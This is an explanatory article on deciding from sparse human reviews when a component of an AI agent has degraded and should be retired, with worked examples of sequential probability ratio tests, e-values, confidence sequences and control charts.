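# Using Few Human Reviews to Decide When a Component of an AI Agent Has Degraded and Should Be Retired

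## Components, human verdicts and the decision to retire

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Developers build most agents from parts such as written rules, prompts, stored procedures, checkers that each look for one kind of fault, and smaller agents that handle side tasks. A component is a part that operators can remove while the rest of the agent keeps running.

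A component can get worse without anyone editing it. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) observes that stored procedures go stale as tasks, tools, safety constraints and the underlying language models change. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the component, repair it or retire it (take it out of use). The most direct evidence for that decision is human review of the component's output, but people review very little of it.

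### Rules, skills and sub-agents

The simplest kind of component is a rule. BitsAI-CR, a system that comments on proposed code changes at ByteDance, uses 219 rules. Each rule names a type of issue and its severity, describes the issue, and gives examples of good and bad code (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *BitsAI-CR*). Engineers can switch off a category of rules without retraining the model.

A skill is a stored method that an agent looks up and follows for a recurring kind of task. Li includes code, written instructions and workflows among its possible forms. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition for whether the skill suits the situation and goal, π is the policy for choosing the next action, T is the test for when to stop, and R is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. Separating these parts helps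 with diagnosis. A skill with sound instructions can still produce bad output if C lets it run in situations it doesn't suit, and the repair is then to narrow C and keep the instructions unchanged.

Sub-agents are larger components. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a custom sub-agent is a text file with its own instructions, list of permitted tools and model setting. It works separately from the main conversation and returns a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, and users can disable sub-agents one at a time.

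Real systems nest these parts inside one another. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, a code-review system at the Japanese property company GA technologies. Kleene is a skill inside a developer's coding agent, and it starts three types of reviewer sub-agent. One type uses rules that a language model extracted from colleagues' past review comments. An operator could retire one rule or the whole sub-agent. The sub-agent names the rule behind each comment, so a judgement of the comment can count for or against that rule.

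### What verdicts measure

A finding is one output of a component that a person could judge, such as a reported bug. A verdict is a person's judgement that one finding was right or wrong. Verdicts are scarce because the people who can give them have other work. At ByteDance, staff label a daily sample of the system's comments, generally no more than 10% of them. Users judge a smaller share when rating is optional. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues ran a public tool that comments on research papers, and users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it showed, or 2.5%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, rated about 0.6% of the assistant's turns.

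Dividing the output among components leaves even less to judge for each one. Over 65 days, Kleene's rule-reading sub-agent produced 885 comments that it did not withhold, from 195 rules. Even if somebody had judged every comment, each rule would have received only four to five verdicts on average.

The basic measures are easiest to see in a table. Suppose one checker has looked at 200 code changes and raised at most one finding on each.

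| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reported a finding | 36 (right) | 4 (wrong) | 40 |
| Checker reported nothing | 24 (missed) | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the checker's findings that are right, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The error rate is the share that are wrong, the other 4 of 40, or 10%. It differs from the false-positive rate common in statistics, which is the 4 wrong findings divided by all 140 changes without a problem, or about 3%. Recall is the share of real problems that the checker found, here 36 of 60, or 60%.

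Human verdicts on the checker's findings fill in only the top row of the table, which covers the cases it flagged. Calculating recall also requires the bottom row, which means paying people to search for problems in cases where the checker reported nothing.

The denominator matters as much as the count of errors. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is a share of all findings, including any that nobody assessed, so it is not an error rate. In the votes that Nguyen and colleagues collected, users voted down 283 comments, which is 1% of the comments shown but 41% of those voted on.

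### One wrong verdict in five

Suppose a hypothetical code-review agent has 12 checkers. Its design resembles Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service in which several agents examine a code change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. Each checker in the example receives 5 human verdicts a week, for a total of 60. The operators accept a checker with an error rate of 10% but not one with a rate of 25%. If the rate is between those figures, they would accept either keeping or retiring the checker.

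One checker gets one wrong verdict out of five this week, which can easily happen to a healthy checker. If its true error rate is the acceptable 10% and the verdicts are independent, the chance that all five come back right is 0.9^5, or 0.59. So a healthy checker gets at least one wrong verdict in 41% of weeks. In those weeks its observed error rate is at least 20%, twice the acceptable rate, and a dashboard would probably colour it red. Among 12 healthy checkers, about five will show 20% or worse in any given week.

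One wrong verdict in five also does little to distinguish a good checker from a bad one. A checker with a 10% error rate gives exactly one wrong verdict in 33% of weeks, and a checker with a 25% error rate does so in 40% of weeks, so seeing one error multiplies the odds that the checker is bad by only about 1.2. A standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate after one wrong verdict in five runs from 0.5% to 72%.

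A stricter rule waits for two wrong verdicts in the same week. Like every method, it has to trade false alarms against detection delay. A false alarm is a signal of degradation when the component has not changed, and detection delay is the time, in verdicts or weeks, between a real change and the alarm. Under the two-error rule, each healthy checker raises a false alarm in 8% of weeks, or about one a week across 12 checkers. A checker whose error rate has risen to 25% gets two or more wrong verdicts in only 37% of weeks, so the rule takes 2.7 weeks on average to catch it, or roughly 14 verdicts. Requiring three errors would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

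Combining several weeks of verdicts makes it easier to tell a bad checker from a healthy one. After four weeks, a healthy checker will have collected about 2 wrong verdicts out of 20, and a bad checker about 5. But the combined count is only reliable if the checker stayed the same throughout. If it broke in the fourth week, the good verdicts from the first three will make the decline hard to see.

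### Bad, changed or unnecessary

Operators who say that a component "isn't working" may mean any of three things, and each needs a different comparison.

- Is the component bad? This compares its error rate with a fixed line, such as the 10% and 25% of the example. No history is necessary.
- Has it changed? This compares the component with its own baseline, the error rate that counts as normal for it.
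- Would the agent be better without it? This compares the whole agent with and without the component.

Whether a component is bad and whether it has changed are separate questions. A checker that has run at 26% since its first day is bad but has not changed. One that has gone from 2% to 9% is still acceptable, but something changed it, and the cause may still be present. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction between "Is this answer good?" and "Has the system's behavior changed?" To answer the second question, Xie's procedure estimates how a score behaves in normal running, then applies a rule that signals lasting departures from that behavior, with a threshold that limits false alarms.

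Human verdicts on a component's findings cannot show whether the agent would do better without it, however many are collected. A checker with a 20% error rate may be the only one that catches a certain security hole, and another may make no errors but find only what other checkers already catch. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends removing the component and rerunning the same tasks with everything else fixed. Keeping everything else fixed is hard, because deleting a skill also shortens the text the model has to read. The tasks must also be ones where the component does something. Jarmak dropped one candidate task from a tool comparison after the agent worked through 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The model may also have learned to do without a skill, so *Beyond Gain* (2026) bases retirement on the level of performance as well as the gain from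 the skill.

Some components never produce anything to judge. Of the 464 Kleene rules that had an opportunity to run, 205 never appeared as the basis of a comment. The situation a rule describes may not have come up, the sub-agent may have failed to open the rule, or it may have read the rule and correctly made no comment. Kleene's records don't show which of these happened. Asada and colleagues advise teams to log which rules the sub-agent consulted and judged inapplicable before concluding that an unused rule is unnecessary.

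### Five actions and what each mistake costs

Retiring a component is the last of several options. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses to an alarm. These five actions cover most of what an operator can do about a component with few verdicts.

| Action | What happens | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The component runs unchanged | Users go on reading wrong findings and may start to ignore the right ones |
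| Sample more | Reviewers judge more of its findings for a while | Expert hours go to a healthy component, or a bad one runs on during the count |
| Repair | Someone rewrites it, narrows where it applies or changes its model | A sound component may get worse, and its earlier verdicts no longer describe it |
| Probation | It still runs, but must improve or go | Users put up with a hopeless component until the period ends |
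| Retirement | Operators take it out of use | Problems that it used to catch now slip through |

The two large mistakes are keeping a bad component and retiring a good one. At ByteDance, Sun and colleagues found that developers ignored review comments altogether when there were too many, and that inaccurate comments in the early stages significantly damaged users' trust. Keeping one bad checker can therefore lead developers to ignore the other eleven. But a checker that is wrong 25% of the time is still right three times in four. If it reports 50 findings a week, the increase from 10% has added seven or eight wrong ones, while retiring it would lose 37 or 38 right ones. Whether to retire it depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a wasted minute, which statistical methods can't determine.

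How easily operators can reverse the decision also matters. *EvoMoSkill* (2026), a method for building skill libraries, turns a skill into an inactive draft if it deteriorates beyond a tolerance for a sustained period. The draft can then be revised and evaluated again. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects new skills until enough evidence has accumulated. It then bans a skill permanently only if even the optimistic end of its estimated usefulness is below zero; a skill that the model has merely outgrown may come back. Operators with five verdicts a week have good reason to make ordinary retirement reversible too, since decisions based on so little evidence will sometimes be wrong.

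In practice, components are kept by default. By the end of the study period, GA technologies had deleted 37 of the 544 rules it had deployed in Kleene. This is weak evidence that the other 507 were worth keeping, because the company had not tested any policy for keeping or removing rules. Asada and colleagues conclude that extracting a rule and keeping it are separate decisions, and that new rules should start as provisional.

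### Which verdicts are usable

The arithmetic above assumes that the judged findings resemble the unjudged ones, which random selection ensures. Voluntary votes can violate this assumption because people tend to click when something has pleased or annoyed them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that sends human reviewers a random subsample of each day's items, chosen with known probabilities. Jarmak warns against reviewing only the cases where a person and an automated judge disagree, because errors that two automated parts share never reach the sample. Operators may safely sample one checker more heavily than another, but if reviewers pick out the suspicious-looking findings within a checker, its error rate will look worse than it is unless the analyst corrects for the selection.

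Each verdict also needs a record of the component that produced the finding, its version and the language model it ran on. Jarmak lists the exact prompts, tool definitions and model settings among the things to hold fixed or write down, along with dates where the supplier offers no stable version number. The model is the easiest item to overlook. Claude Code's built-in sub-agent Explore always ran on Haiku, a small and cheap model, until version 2.1.198. Since then it has used the main conversation's model, so verdicts from before and after that release describe two different components with the same name. Custom sub-agents also inherit the main conversation's model by default, so switching models there changes them even if their files stay the same. Asada and colleagues declined to compare models because GA technologies did not pin the model behind Kleene's comments.

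Finally, reviewers need a written rule for what counts as "wrong". Anthropic invites users of Code Review to click thumbs-down if a finding was "wrong or noisy", but these are different problems with different remedies. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort their 283 downvotes by likely reason and checked a sample by hand. They counted 109 false positives, 49 trivial nitpicks, 43 unreasonable demands for detail and 63 correct points that the author had dismissed. Most of the rest came from garbled text. If every downvote means "wrong", the tool was wrong in 41% of the 690 votes. That figure falls to 29% without the correct points and garbled text, and to 16% if only false positives count. By the standards of the invented agent, the first two figures are unacceptable and the last is in the range where either decision is acceptable.

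Jarmak recommends that domain experts write the rule, with borderline cases as examples, and revise it until two of them can apply it separately and agree. The record should include the version of the rule used for each verdict, so that a stricter definition of "wrong" is not mistaken for a decline in the component.

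## Theory: sequential tests that can be checked after every verdict

Verdicts on a component arrive a few at a time, and operators want to check the total whenever new ones come in. A sequential test is a statistical test that limits the chance of a wrong conclusion across all these checks, whereas an ordinary significance test limits it only if they check once. It also gives a rule for when to stop collecting verdicts and what to conclude.

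### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

In an ordinary test, a result is significant if a healthy checker would do at least that badly by luck less than 5% of the time. After four weeks, a checker in the example has 20 verdicts. A healthy checker gets five or more of them wrong 4.3% of the time, so five wrong verdicts count as significant. An operator who runs this test once, after the fourth week, will raise a false alarm on 4.3% of healthy checkers.

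An operator who tests a healthy checker every week risks a false alarm each time. If each week's verdicts get a separate test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in t weeks is 1 − 0.95^t, which is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software tool for tracking deployed AI systems, gives this formula.

Testing the accumulated total each week raises the false-alarm rate less, because each total shares most of its data with the one before, but it still raises it. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's finding that ten unadjusted looks at the growing data of a medical trial raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. His remedy was to require a p-value below 1.07% at each of the ten looks. That works when the number of looks is planned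 in advance, which it can't be for a checker in daily use with no planned end.

Analysts can instead spread the 5% over an endless series of looks, allowing less error at each one. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated repeated testing with and without this correction on yes-or-no data. Without it, the false alarm rate soon exceeded the allowed 10%. With it, the test was much less sensitive than one designed for continuous checking, because the correction does not account for the data that overlapping looks share.

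### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1945. To use it, the operator chooses two error rates in advance, here 10% for a healthy checker and 25% for a bad one. After each verdict, the operator uses the test to decide whether to conclude that the checker is bad, conclude that it is healthy, or wait for another verdict.

The choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if the checker is bad, divided by their probability if it is healthy. For W wrong verdicts and R right ones, it is

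(0.25/0.10)^W × (0.75/0.90)^R

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum. Each wrong verdict adds ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.916, and each right one adds ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.182, so one wrong verdict cancels about five right ones. A week with one wrong verdict in five raises the sum by only 0.19, the logarithm of the factor of 1.2 in the odds calculated earlier.

The operator also chooses two error probabilities, α for condemning a healthy checker (here 5%) and β for clearing a bad one (here 10%). *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) derives the stopping limits from α and β as follows.

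Suppose the operator condemns a checker once the likelihood ratio reaches some number K. Then every sequence of verdicts that ends in condemnation is at least K times as probable for a bad checker as for a healthy one. Adding up all such sequences gives

P(condemn, if bad) ≥ K × P(condemn, if healthy), or 1 − β ≥ Kα

So K can be at most (1 − β)/α, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Wald's test uses this value as the upper limit, and ln 18 = 2.89. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit of ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The operator condemns the checker when the sum reaches 2.89, clears it when the sum falls to −2.25, and waits for another verdict while the sum is in between.

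Three wrong verdicts in a row bring the sum to 2.75, just short of the upper limit, so a fourth is needed to condemn a new checker. Twelve right verdicts in a row bring the sum to −2.19, and a thirteenth clears the checker. Operators who look at the results once a week need only a table of counts.

| Verdicts so far | Condemn if wrong verdicts number at least | Clear if wrong verdicts number at most |
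|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | not yet possible |
| 10 | 5 | not yet possible |
| 15 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 |
| 25 | 7 | 2 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 |

After 20 verdicts, the SPRT requires six wrong ones, while the single significance test required five. The stricter count is one drawback of looking every week. A healthy checker typically has two wrong verdicts by then and a bad one has five, so in either case the operator would still be waiting for a decision.

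### How many verdicts the test needs

The average length of the test follows from how fast the sum drifts. For a healthy checker, the average change per verdict is 0.10 × 0.916 − 0.90 × 0.182 = −0.072. For a bad one it is 0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 = +0.092. A theorem known as Wald's equation states that the average total equals the average change per verdict times the average number of verdicts. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, uses it to get the expected number of verdicts:

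- If the checker is bad: (0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25) / 0.092 ≈ 26 verdicts, or about five weeks.
- If the checker is healthy: (0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 2.89) / 0.072 ≈ 28 verdicts, or between five and six weeks.

A fixed-length test with the same error probabilities needs about 49 verdicts, or nearly ten weeks. The operator condemns a checker if nine or more of the 49 are wrong. Coad describes an easy improvement, which is to stop at the ninth wrong verdict because the result can no longer change. This leaves the error probabilities unchanged and shortens the wait for a bad checker to about 35 verdicts. The SPRT saves more, and Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or smaller error probabilities needs fewer verdicts on average under either of the two rates.

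The figures of 26 and 28 ignore overshoot. They assume the sum stops exactly on a limit, when in practice it jumps past. Four wrong verdicts in a row, for example, take it to 3.67, well above the upper limit of 2.89. The real averages are therefore a few verdicts higher. Lauritzen calls the error negligible in most interesting cases, but here a single wrong verdict covers almost a third of the distance to the upper limit. Overshoot cannot raise the error probabilities much, though. The derivation above guarantees that a healthy checker's chance of being condemned is at most 1/18, or 5.6%.

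The error rate observed when a test stops is an unreliable estimate of the checker's true rate. A checker rejected after four straight errors, for example, has an observed error rate of 100%, though its true rate may be lower. Coad notes that stopping early biases even estimators that are normally unbiased, and that the usual confidence interval is very poor unless the limits are far apart.

### What the test assumes

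The calculation treats the true error rate as either 10% or 25%. A checker with a rate below 10% is easier to clear, and one with a rate above 25% is easier to condemn. At 40%, condemnation takes about 11 verdicts. Rates between 10% and 25% are harder to decide. At 16.6%, the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, so it moves at random until it reaches one of the limits. That takes about 39 verdicts on average, again ignoring overshoot, and ends in condemnation 44% of the time. The operators in the example accept either decision in this range, so the nearly even odds do no harm. The long wait does take up expert time, which a cap on the number of verdicts would limit.

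The test also assumes that the verdicts are independent. Suppose a checker misunderstands one shared library and reports four wrong findings in the same code change. A reviewer marks all four as wrong, and the sum passes the upper limit because of one misunderstanding. Taking at most one finding from each code change would prevent this. Verdicts can also become dependent as people use the agent over time. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops, so successive outputs of a deployed language model are not independent draws from a fixed source.

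Finally, the test assumes a constant mix of cases. Suppose a checker is wrong 5% of the time on new code and 30% of the time on old code. If a fifth of its findings concern old code, its overall error rate is 10%. If a migration project raises that share to four fifths, the overall rate rises to 25%, which is exactly the rate that defines a bad checker, even though the checker itself has not changed.

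### Adjusting for difficult cases

Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, because surgeons who accept the sickest patients have more patients die. They usually give each patient a predicted risk and test whether outcomes are worse than predicted. For a case with expected error rate p, the "bad" hypothesis is that the odds of an error are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a fixed factor F. A wrong verdict then adds ln(F/(1 − p + Fp)) to the sum, and a right one adds ln(1/(1 − p + Fp)).

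Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3, so setting F = 3 extends the running example to easier and harder cases.

| Type of case | Expected error rate | Rate if the checker is bad | Wrong verdict adds | Right verdict adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code | 5% | 14% | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Average | 10% | 25% | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| Old code | 30% | 56% | 0.63 | −0.47 |

An error on an easy case now counts more against the checker than an error on a hard one, and a success on a hard case counts more in its favor than a success on an easy one. A migration to old code no longer triggers an alarm by itself. But the adjusted test only measures whether the checker does worse than expected on each kind of case, so a checker that passes may still give its users one wrong finding in four. Operators who care about that should also test the unadjusted rate.

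Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a test of this kind to old medical records to see when it could have raised an alarm. For heart operations on children under one year old at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, the test, with reasonable limits, could have signalled after the publication of a national register of heart surgery for 1991. Another dataset, from a team of adult heart surgeons in London, showed no significant deviation from expected performance.

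The other records concerned Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. The alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate analysts compared his with. Police arrested him in 1998. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) emphasise in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that the 1985 date is only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time.

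Retrospective studies of known disasters show that a test can catch a bad case, but they provide little evidence of how many innocent people it would flag. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a feasibility study of this problem, in which researchers at Imperial College London used CUSUM, a related running-total method, to monitor 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. The method flagged 12 doctors. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age, and the data contained very little else about how ill the patients were. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such methods for screening, with a cautious investigation after each signal. The equivalent for a checker is to read its wrong findings before retiring it.

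*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports a risk-adjusted SPRT on 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts, with the same error probabilities as the running example, 5% and 10%. The test was set to raise an alert if the odds of death within 30 days were at least double those expected. In 83 yearly hospital records, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five at two hospitals. The test's agreement with an established method is reassuring, but both methods depended on detailed patient data, and few operators have comparable data on how difficult a code change is.

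Monitoring many checkers at once raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated testing does. With 12 healthy checkers and a 5% chance of condemning each, the chance of condemning at least one is 46%. Dividing the 5% among the 12 checkers raises the upper limit from 2.89 to 5.38. Condemning a checker then takes six wrong verdicts in a row at the start of the test, or about 50 verdicts on average if its error rate is 25%. The detection delay rises from about five weeks to about ten.

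### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

The SPRT ends when it reaches a limit. Operators often want more flexibility. They want to look whenever they like, stop if the budget runs out, and resume a month later. Statisticians call a test "anytime-valid" if its false alarm guarantee still holds under these conditions. Xie considers such tests a natural fit for language models in repeated use.

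The basic tool is the e-value, a nonnegative number that is calculated from data and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One example is the likelihood ratio for a single verdict, which is 2.5 for a wrong verdict and 5/6 for a right one. If the checker is healthy, with an error rate of exactly 10%, the average is 0.10 × 2.5 + 0.90 × 5/6 = 1.

The test can be seen as a series of bets that the checker's error rate is above 10%. A gambler starts with one unit of money. Each wrong verdict multiplies the money by 2.5, and each right verdict reduces it by a sixth. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair and the gambler's average fortune stays at 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler tends to lose money. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the error rate is above 10%.

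Two inequalities give a threshold for the fortune. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20 at any single look. Ville's inequality extends this bound to all looks together, so the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is also at most one in 20.

If the gambler stops playing on reaching 20, the average fortune is still at most 1, because no stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one. If the gambler reaches 20 with a share q of healthy checkers, those checkers alone contribute at least 20q to that average. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%.

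In the running example, the operator condemns a checker when the sum reaches ln 20 = 3.00, slightly higher than the SPRT's 2.89. There is no lower limit, so the operator never formally clears a checker. Condemning a checker that has been bad from the start takes about 32 verdicts on average, compared with 26 for the SPRT. In return, the operator can look at any time and stop for any reason without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

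The guarantee also rests on weaker assumptions. The 25% figure affects only how fast the gambler wins against a bad checker, and a poor guess at it cannot cause extra false alarms. The gambler may change the size of the bet, as long as each bet is placed before its verdict. The findings need not be fully independent, provided that each one's chance of being wrong, given all earlier verdicts, is at most 10%. Four wrong findings with one common cause still break this condition, because after the first error, another is far more likely.

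The method's main weakness is that a long healthy record delays the detection of a later failure. Suppose a checker gets 10 of its first 100 verdicts wrong, which is the healthy rate. The sum falls to −7.2. If the checker's error rate then rises to 25%, the sum takes about 111 more verdicts, or 22 weeks, to reach 3.00, compared with six or seven weeks for a checker that was bad from its first day. An SPRT prevents such a large fall by stopping at −2.25, but the operator must then start another test. Nine tests in a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a healthy checker a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

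### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence turns these bets into a running estimate of the error rate. The analyst sets up a separate bet against every possible rate, such as 5%, 10% and 15%, and discards a rate once the bet against it has multiplied the stake by 20. The remaining rates form an interval, which the analyst updates after each verdict. The true rate is discarded only if the bet against it reaches 20 times the stake, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. The interval therefore contains the true rate at all times with at least 95% probability, while an ordinary confidence interval offers this guarantee only at one sample size fixed in advance. The test raises an alarm when the lower end of the interval exceeds the acceptable rate.

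GLIDE provides a version for weekly batches. It estimates the error rate in each batch, averages the estimates, and subtracts a margin that depends on how much they vary. The margin comes from averaging over bets of many sizes, so the user does not have to guess a bad checker's error rate in advance. This generality makes the test slow when batches are small. With an acceptable error rate of 10% and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the margin is at least 4.5 divided by the number of batches. If a checker's observed error rate stayed at 25% every week, the alarm would need more than 30 weeks. The formula treats each batch as one number between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that it came from five separate right-or-wrong verdicts. The documentation also warns that an average over the whole history reacts slowly to recent decline, and suggests averaging only the latest batches.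 Another version adds cheap automated labels to the human ones.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used confidence sequences to build an alarm for deployed models. Many existing tests reacted to any change in the incoming data, including changes that left the model as accurate as before. The alarm was designed to go off only when performance had fallen by more than a tolerance the user chooses.

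The analyst first calculates an upper bound on the baseline error rate from a labelled sample collected before deployment. As labels arrive after deployment, the analyst uses a confidence sequence to update a lower bound on the current error rate. The procedure raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Some of the bounds remain valid even if the error rate keeps drifting, but the test then applies to the average error rate so far.

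In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a baseline sample of 1,000 cases, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and up to 2,000 cases after the shift, repeating it 250 times for each size of shift. Bounds built from bets detected harmful shifts most often and with the fewest cases. The researchers then fed distorted images, in batches of 50, to a network trained to read handwritten digits and looked for a 10-point rise in errors. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the distortions they tried. In a test with photographs, the network gave a set of possible labels for each image. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently made these sets miss the right label too often.

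They also ran a rival method that tests for any departure from a stable stream of data. It reacted in much the same way to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. When the data were bad from the first case, it detected nothing, because the stream was stable. For the same reason, it would miss a checker that has been bad since its first day.

These experiments used far more labels than most components will ever get. At five verdicts a week, a baseline sample of 1,000 would take almost four years to collect. The procedure also lets operators test against a fixed error rate, such as 10%, without collecting a baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas rejected the SPRT because it requires known probability distributions, but this matters less for right-or-wrong verdicts, where the error rate determines the distribution. An operator who can specify an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate gets a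 faster answer from the SPRT's likelihood ratio.

### E-valuator and tests within a single run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) applies the same mathematics to a single run of an agent. A second model, called a verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. The aim is to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer while rarely stopping one that would have succeeded.

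The test statistic is again a likelihood ratio, the probability of the scores so far in failing runs divided by their probability in successful ones. These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, using a simple classifier for each step. Because an estimated ratio does not satisfy Ville's inequality exactly, the method also sets its alarm limit from data. It records the highest ratio reached in each of a separate group of successful past runs and picks a limit that few of them exceeded.

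Sadhuka and colleagues tested this with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. They allowed a false alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Method on HotpotQA | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a limit based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
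| Verifier score with a limit set from past runs | 12% | 36% |

Using the verifier's score directly exceeded the promised false alarm rate by a wide margin. The limit based on Ville's inequality exceeded it only slightly here and caught more failing runs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, stopping bad runs early let the agent keep 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The other verifier-based methods needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

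A false alarm rate of 40% may be tolerable for stopping a run that the agent can try again, but it is too high for retiring a component. Stricter limits need more labelled runs: the method's formula requires at least eight successful past runs for a 40% limit and at least 116 for a 5% limit. Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a few hundred for good performance. The operators in the running example could collect that many verdicts for the whole agent within a couple of months, but collecting even the minimum of 116 for a single checker would take at least 23 weeks.

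## Theory: control charts for a stream of right-or-wrong verdicts

A control chart tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. Factories use these charts on machines that may run well for years before they break, and a component in daily use may likewise work well for a long time before it degrades. The betting test in the previous section is slow to catch such late failures.

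Control charts react faster than the betting test because they offer a weaker guarantee. The betting test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, whereas a chart will eventually raise one on every healthy checker. The operator chooses the average time until that false alarm, called the in-control average run length.

### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart, an American engineer and statistician, set out the oldest kind of chart in a 1931 book on manufacturing. It begins with a baseline period, in which the operator estimates the normal error rate from several groups of verdicts. NCSS's *P Charts*, a software manual, advises investigating any abnormal group in this period and removing it from the estimate. The operator then draws limits three standard deviations from the baseline, and any later group outside them raises an alarm. For a baseline p and groups of n verdicts, the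 upper limit is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline of 10% and weekly groups of 5, this comes to 0.10 + 3 × 0.134 = 0.50. Two wrong verdicts make 40% and three make 60%, so it takes at least three to trigger the alarm. A healthy checker gets three or more wrong in 0.86% of weeks, which means a false alarm about every 117 weeks. A checker whose error rate has risen to 25% gets three or more wrong in 10.4% of weeks, so the chart takes about 9.7 weeks on average to detect the change.

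The factor of three suits measurements that follow a bell curve, where a healthy process exceeds the upper limit once in about 740 groups. Error counts in groups of five don't follow a bell curve, and the true rate of false alarms here is six times higher. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* therefore uses exact binomial probabilities to set the limits for small groups, allowing at most a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per group. By that standard the alarm needs four wrong verdicts out of five, the next possible setting after three. False alarms then come 42 years apart on average, but the chart takes an average of 64 weeks to catch the bad checker.

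Larger groups allow finer settings but take longer to fill. With groups of 20 verdicts, each collected over four weeks, the upper limit is 30.1%. Six wrong verdicts are exactly 30%, so it takes seven to raise the alarm. The delay in catching the bad checker grows to about 19 weeks, while false alarms come 32 years apart. Raising the alarm at six instead would shorten the delay to about 10 weeks but cause a false alarm roughly every seven years.

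### CUSUM

Shewhart's chart treats each group of verdicts separately. If a checker gets two of its five verdicts wrong every week for four weeks, the weekly chart never raises an alarm, although 8 wrong out of 20 is strong evidence against the checker. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward from one verdict to the next.

The CUSUM uses the same increments as Wald's test, +0.92 for a wrong verdict and −0.18 for a right one, but the sum never falls below zero:

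new sum = max(0, old sum + increment)

The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, here 4. The table below shows a checker that starts well and then gets two verdicts wrong in most weeks.

| Week | Verdicts | Sum after each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 0.92, 0.73, 0.55 |
| 2 | all right | 0.37, 0.19, 0.00, 0, 0 |
| 3 | right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0, 0.92, 0.73, 1.65, 1.47 |
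| 4 | wrong, right, right, wrong, right | 2.38, 2.20, 2.02, 2.94, 2.75 |
| 5 | right, wrong, wrong | 2.57, 3.49, 4.40 (alarm) |

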